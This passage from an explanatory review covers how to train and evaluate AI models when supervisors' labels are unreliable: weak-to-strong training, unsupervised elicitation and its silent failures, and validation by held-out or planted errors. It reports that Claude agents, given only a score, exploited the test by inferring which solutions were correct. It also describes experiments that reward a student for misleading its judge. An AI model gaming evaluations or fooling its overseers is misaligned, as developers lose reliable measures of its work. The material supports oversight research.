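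When a judge had trained on these skewed images, students trained on its labels for equally skewed images still beat it on average. Their advantage shrank when the judge labeled a more balanced set, even though a balanced set would normally be better for training. This is probably because a biased judge does worst on the exceptions, so including more of them adds more mistakes with the same pattern. When the judge had trained on balanced images, including more exceptions helped the student.

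In Liu and colleagues' mathematical model, the student's advantage over the judge tends to fall with the square of the difference between the share of exceptions in the judge's training data and the share in the student's. If the difference is large enough, the student can fail to beat the judge even with unlimited labels. So a developer who adds unusual cases to improve coverage may make the student worse if the judge uses a shortcut on those cases.

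Their remedy has two parts. After ordinary training, they kept only the images on which the student was most confident and trained it again on the judge's labels for those. They also replaced the usual loss, −log p, with

(1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability the student gives to the judge's label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. If the student gives the judge's label a 1% chance, the usual loss is 4.6, but with q at 0.5 the new loss is only 1.8. A confident disagreement with the judge therefore pulls the student less strongly toward the judge's answer.

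The remedy raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose by 21% relative to ordinary training on images of birds, and by 4% and 8% on two other sets of images. With a biased judge and balanced images, the filter mattered more than the new loss, partly because it removed a disproportionate share of the exceptions. Burns and colleagues had tried the same loss in their own experiments and found no improvement.

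This is good evidence that a filter can reduce the effect of a patterned bias, but the filter used the student's confidence, not the judge's. A judge who relies on a shortcut may confidently mislabel a cow on sand. The judges were image classifiers, and human shortcuts may be harder to correct or easier for a student to learn.

A weak model's labels can also miss features of the task that the model cannot represent. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute part of the gap between weak and true labels to this problem, citing *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). For instance, a reviewer who has never heard of bugs caused by the timing of two processes will grade programs without regard to them. The student may know about such bugs from pretraining, but training on these labels does not teach it to use that knowledge when it grades code.

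More labels of the same quality may not help. In the theories by Awano and Suzuki and by Yao and colleagues, the judge's error limits how accurately the student is guaranteed to learn, no matter how many labels it trains on.

### Which human errors each policy can survive

These results suggest that the four policies protect against different errors.

| Human error | Discard uncertain labels | Train on the best guess | Help the judge first | Weight or reroute |
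|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes on recognizably hard work | Survives, but loses useful labels | Survives with enough labels | Survives, and needs fewer labels | Survives |
| Patterned guesses on recognizably hard work | Survives if labeled neighbors cover the hard cases | Fails if the student learns the pattern | Survives if help changes the judge's rule | Survives if a second judge doesn't share the pattern |
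| Confident mistakes of one type | Fails | Fails unless the student resists them | Survives if help exposes the flaw | Fails if it relies on the judge's doubt |
| A feature the judge can't recognize | Fails unless the student uses it anyway | Fails unless the student uses it anyway | Survives if help makes the feature visible | Survives only if another judge can recognize it |

Discarding uncertain labels makes most sense when the judge's mistakes follow a pattern, and keeping them when the mistakes are random. Human guesses on hard tasks probably contain both kinds of mistake. People who can't follow an argument tend to judge it by its length, confidence and polish, which a language model can easily detect. Their judgments also vary at random, and training can average out that variation.

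A developer could estimate the mixture by paying an expert to check a sample of the uncertain labels, then training a small model to predict from the work which of them are wrong. If the model succeeds, the mistakes have a pattern that the student could probably learn too, so the developer should discard those labels or send them to a better judge. If it fails, keeping them is safer, though a stronger student might still find a pattern that the small model missed.

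## How can success be checked where nobody has the answers?

Researchers need to know the right answers to measure whether a policy for uncertain labels works. The weak-to-strong, sandwiching and easy-to-hard experiments all used tasks with an answer key, but developers need the policies most on tasks without one. Experts can spot-check labels that a less skilled judge found hard, but not when the experts are unsure too.

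### What weak-to-strong experiments leave out

Burns and colleagues said their 2023 experiments may be easier than supervising a model more capable than people, partly because student models may learn to copy people's mistakes more easily than a small model's mistakes.

The other is pretraining leakage. The human writing the students were pretrained on very likely included simple science questions like those in one of the tests, so training on weak labels may have brought out answers the students had already seen people give. A model might acquire a superhuman skill through reinforcement learning, without ever reading an example of it, and that skill could be harder to bring out. The team suspects that leakage helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning. If so, good results from a few examples in a prompt are an especially poor guide to future models.

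The experiment with AlexNet's image labels partly answers this concern, because that student had never seen a label in pretraining. The experiments by Yao and colleagues on partly trained models show that a student needs enough pretraining to beat its judge, but not whether pretraining helps by giving it general knowledge or by exposing it to people's answers. To find out, researchers could remove those answers from the pretraining data and repeat the experiments.

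Burns and colleagues also suggest having third graders supervise the strongest available models. If the results resembled those with small models as supervisors, the difference between human and model mistakes would be less of a concern.

### Choosing when to stop

Some training choices also depend on the answer key. One is when to stop, because a student's agreement with its judge can keep rising after its accuracy has started to fall.

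Burns and colleagues describe using the true answers to decide when to stop training as cheating, and don't count it as a valid method. The timing matters less with the confidence loss. When the judge was much weaker than the student, choosing the stopping point with the true answers instead of the judge's labels raised PGR by about 15 percentage points with ordinary training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

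The same difficulty applies to choosing how many labels to keep when filtering and how much weight to give the student's own answers. Burns and colleagues checked their students against the true answers many times while developing their methods, although they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. A developer could choose the settings on a similar task that has an answer key, but the best settings often differ between tasks.

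### Testing on less convenient data

If a judge's labels on hard cases are unreliable, a developer can try to do without them. Easy-to-hard methods train on reliable labels for easy cases. Unsupervised elicitation uses no outside labels and tries to find the answers a model already represents as true. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned models on their own labels, chosen to be consistent with one another. In tests of math, truthfulness and chat preferences, these models performed as well as models trained on true labels and better than models trained on crowdsourced human labels.

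Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test data make such methods look too good. The data often contain similar numbers of true and false claims, every claim has a definite answer, and no other feature stands out more than truth. The researchers built datasets that lacked each of these advantages and tried several methods on pretrained Llama 3.1 models:

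- Bootstrapped prompting has the model label some claims, then puts those labels in the prompt as examples for the next round.
- Contrast-consistent search (CCS) adds "yes" and "no" to the same claim. It then looks for a direction in the model's internal activity along which the two versions get confident, opposite scores.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the direction along which the differences between the two versions vary most.
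- The easy-to-hard method trains a linear probe on true labels for a much easier task, comparing numbers.

The first challenge was a distracting feature. The 8-billion-parameter model had to pick which of two solutions to a grade-school math problem was correct. When the prompt mentioned that a professor favored one randomly chosen answer, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2.

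The methods also had trouble answering the question in the prompt. When asked whether political statements were factually correct, every method except the PCA ensembles, which combine many directions, gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On comments from a news site, nearly all the methods' answers matched toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

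These results make the concern about imitation more concrete. If a professor's opinion is more prominent in a model than the truth, a method that looks for the most prominent feature may find what people believe rather than what is true.

The second challenge was unbalanced data. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. They measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used those sequences scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which didn't use them, scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with the smaller one.

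Even the 0.87 may overstate how well a probe detects malicious sequences. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and no commands in the malicious ones, so a probe could have picked up differences in style.

On unbalanced math data, CCS and PCA got worse when every training solution was correct, as the researchers expected, but not when every solution was wrong. Both methods subtract the average activity for the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and do the same for the "no" versions. If every solution is wrong, every "yes" is false and every "no" is true, so the subtraction should remove the information about truth. The researchers don't explain why the methods still worked.

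### Confidence on questions without a factual answer

The third challenge mixed math solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong ones low scores and opinions scores in between. Canavan and colleagues measured

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

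where G is the set of scores on math, P is the set of scores on politics, Var is the variance and μ is the average. The table shows how the measure behaves with invented scores:

| Variance on math | Variance on politics | Difference between averages | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 94% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 10% |

With the 70-billion-parameter model, every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some that were good at ranking correct math solutions above wrong ones. This means several methods were about as confident on politics as on math. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that bootstrapped prompting marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

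Other methods failed in a less worrying way, by learning to tell math from politics, which produces a low score like the one in the table's last row. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture of questions is unrealistic. But a probe trained on true labels, with a target of 0.5 for opinions, did well, so the model's internal activity contained enough information to do better.

The researchers hoped combining methods would help. They trained probes on the CCS objective and the easy labels together, and they built ensembles of 128 or 256 directions, weighted by agreement with one another or by performance on the easy task. Some combinations did better on some tests, but none was reliable across all three challenges. The PCA ensembles, for example, avoided the political distraction but not the toxicity one.

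The study did not test weak-to-strong training or any other fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that those methods would fail in the same way. A judge's labels might help by indicating which feature matters, as long as the judge's errors don't also correlate with political leaning. The models also answered without reasoning first, and stronger models that reason might be less easily distracted. Still, the results are a warning about any method that relies on the student's own confidence, as the confidence loss does.

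### Failure without a warning

Canavan and colleagues worry most about silent failure, in which a method stops working and nobody can tell. A developer might validate a method on grade-school math, then use it to check whether AI systems are breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If the method tracked some feature other than the intended one there, it would still produce confident answers, and the developer would have no answer key to check them against.

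Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that nobody can calculate an arbitrary model's accuracy on hard cases without assuming something about how those cases differ from easy ones. This is true even with unlimited labeled easy cases and unlabeled hard ones.

For example, suppose half of the easy proofs are valid, and a student approves 90% of the valid ones and 30% of the invalid ones. The student then approves 84% of the hard proofs. Two reasonable assumptions give different estimates of its accuracy on them:

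- If its verdicts are as trustworthy as before, approved proofs are valid 75% of the time and rejected ones are invalid 87.5% of the time. Its accuracy is 77%.
- If it still approves 90% of valid proofs and 30% of invalid ones, then 90% of the hard proofs must be valid. Its accuracy is 88%.

Both assumptions fit the data, and both could be wrong.

Garg and colleagues also offer a practical way to estimate a model's accuracy on hard cases from its confidence. If the model is right on 80% of the easy cases, they find the confidence level that 80% of those cases exceed. The estimated accuracy is the share of hard cases above that level. In tests on several kinds of change in the data, mostly in images, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. But it would badly overestimate the accuracy of a model that stayed confident on questions it couldn't answer, as several models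 did in the political test.

Burns and colleagues suggest looking for other signs of success that don't require answers. A student that has learned the right task should disagree with the judge when the judge is wrong, answer consistently, and need little change to its internal representations. Failing one of these tests would be informative, but passing is weaker evidence, because a model that approves every liberal opinion is also consistent.

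### Keeping expert answers hidden

On tasks that experts can still judge, researchers can hide the experts' answers until training is over, as sandwiching does. This gives direct evidence of whether a method works, but only up to the level of the experts. The answers also become less useful each time someone scores a model against them. If 100 models each have a true accuracy of 75% and make independent errors on a 500-question test, the best will score about 80% by luck.

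When Wen and colleagues had copies of Claude search for better weak-to-strong methods, they removed all labels from the agents' workspace and returned only a PGR score. The agents still found ways to exploit the test. On coding problems, they grouped solutions that probably came from the same model and worked out which groups were more often correct. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours.

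None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Some methods that relied on patterns in the math and coding datasets also passed tests on harder problems, so a separate test set was not enough to expose them. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

### Using models in place of people

Artificial sandwiching replaces the human non-expert with a weaker or deliberately limited model, which can cut an experiment from weeks to hours. For instance, a model that can read only a few pages of a book might question one that has read all of it. Weak-to-strong experiments make the same substitution.

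If the two models differ only in ability, though, the weaker one can do well just by accepting the stronger one's answers. That would not test oversight. Researchers can make the test harder by giving the student a reason to mislead the judge:

reward = J + α(J − R)

Here J is the flawed judge's score, R is the score from a reliable reference, and α sets how much the student gains from fooling the judge. With α at 0.5, an answer that both score 7 earns 7, while an answer that the judge scores 7 and the reference scores 3 earns 9. If the student learns to do good work despite this incentive, the oversight method is fairly robust to the flaws the researchers gave the judge.

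Such experiments are a quick and cheap way to find methods that fail. They can't show how people will err, and AI judges sometimes respond differently from people, as they did in the debates run by Carro and colleagues.

### Planting errors

Developers can also create an answer key by adding known errors to good work. For example, a developer could put hidden flaws in 100 correct programs and mix them with unaltered ones. If the hypothetical judge confidently approved 80 of the flawed programs, the developer would have found the blind spot without asking anyone to grade a hard program.

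Planted errors have to be hard enough to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was too basic to be a useful test, because the models found the errors too easily. Making better errors often meant deleting something, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

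A test also needs unaltered work, because a reviewer that flags everything will catch every planted error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) therefore used one clean copy and three altered copies of each paper, with errors ranging from subtle to blatant. Its authors warn that the planted errors may not resemble the mix that occurs naturally.

A system that catches most planted errors can still miss many of the errors a model makes by itself. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that answers questions by querying a database and withholds answers that score poorly on a set of checks. Fixed rules caught every planted error of the kinds they covered, and checks by an AI judge led the system to withhold 70% to 90% of the other planted errors. But the system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced by itself.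 It also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the correct answers used as controls, so it withheld real mistakes not much more often than correct answers.

Planted errors aren't always easier to catch. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), bugs that contractors inserted into code were harder for people to spot than a set of bugs a model had produced. But the second set contained only bugs that people had already caught. Any such set leaves out the errors people miss, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

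### Waiting for the outcome

Some work that nobody can judge today will be easier to judge later. A research proposal may lead to a useful result, and a program may run for a year without a serious fault. A developer can record the judge's and the student's predictions now and score them once the outcomes are known. This check isn't limited to what experts can recognize in advance, and it uses the real task instead of a substitute.

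But developers usually see outcomes only for the work they go ahead with. If they fund only the proposals a model rates highly, they will never learn which rejected proposals would have succeeded. They could fund a random sample of the rejected ones, but this would be expensive. A good proposal can also fail by bad luck, so they would need many outcomes to compare two judges. By the time those outcomes arrived, developers might be training a much more capable student, and the old results would be a weaker guide for it. Even a program that runs for a year without trouble may contain a security flaw that nobody has exploited yet.
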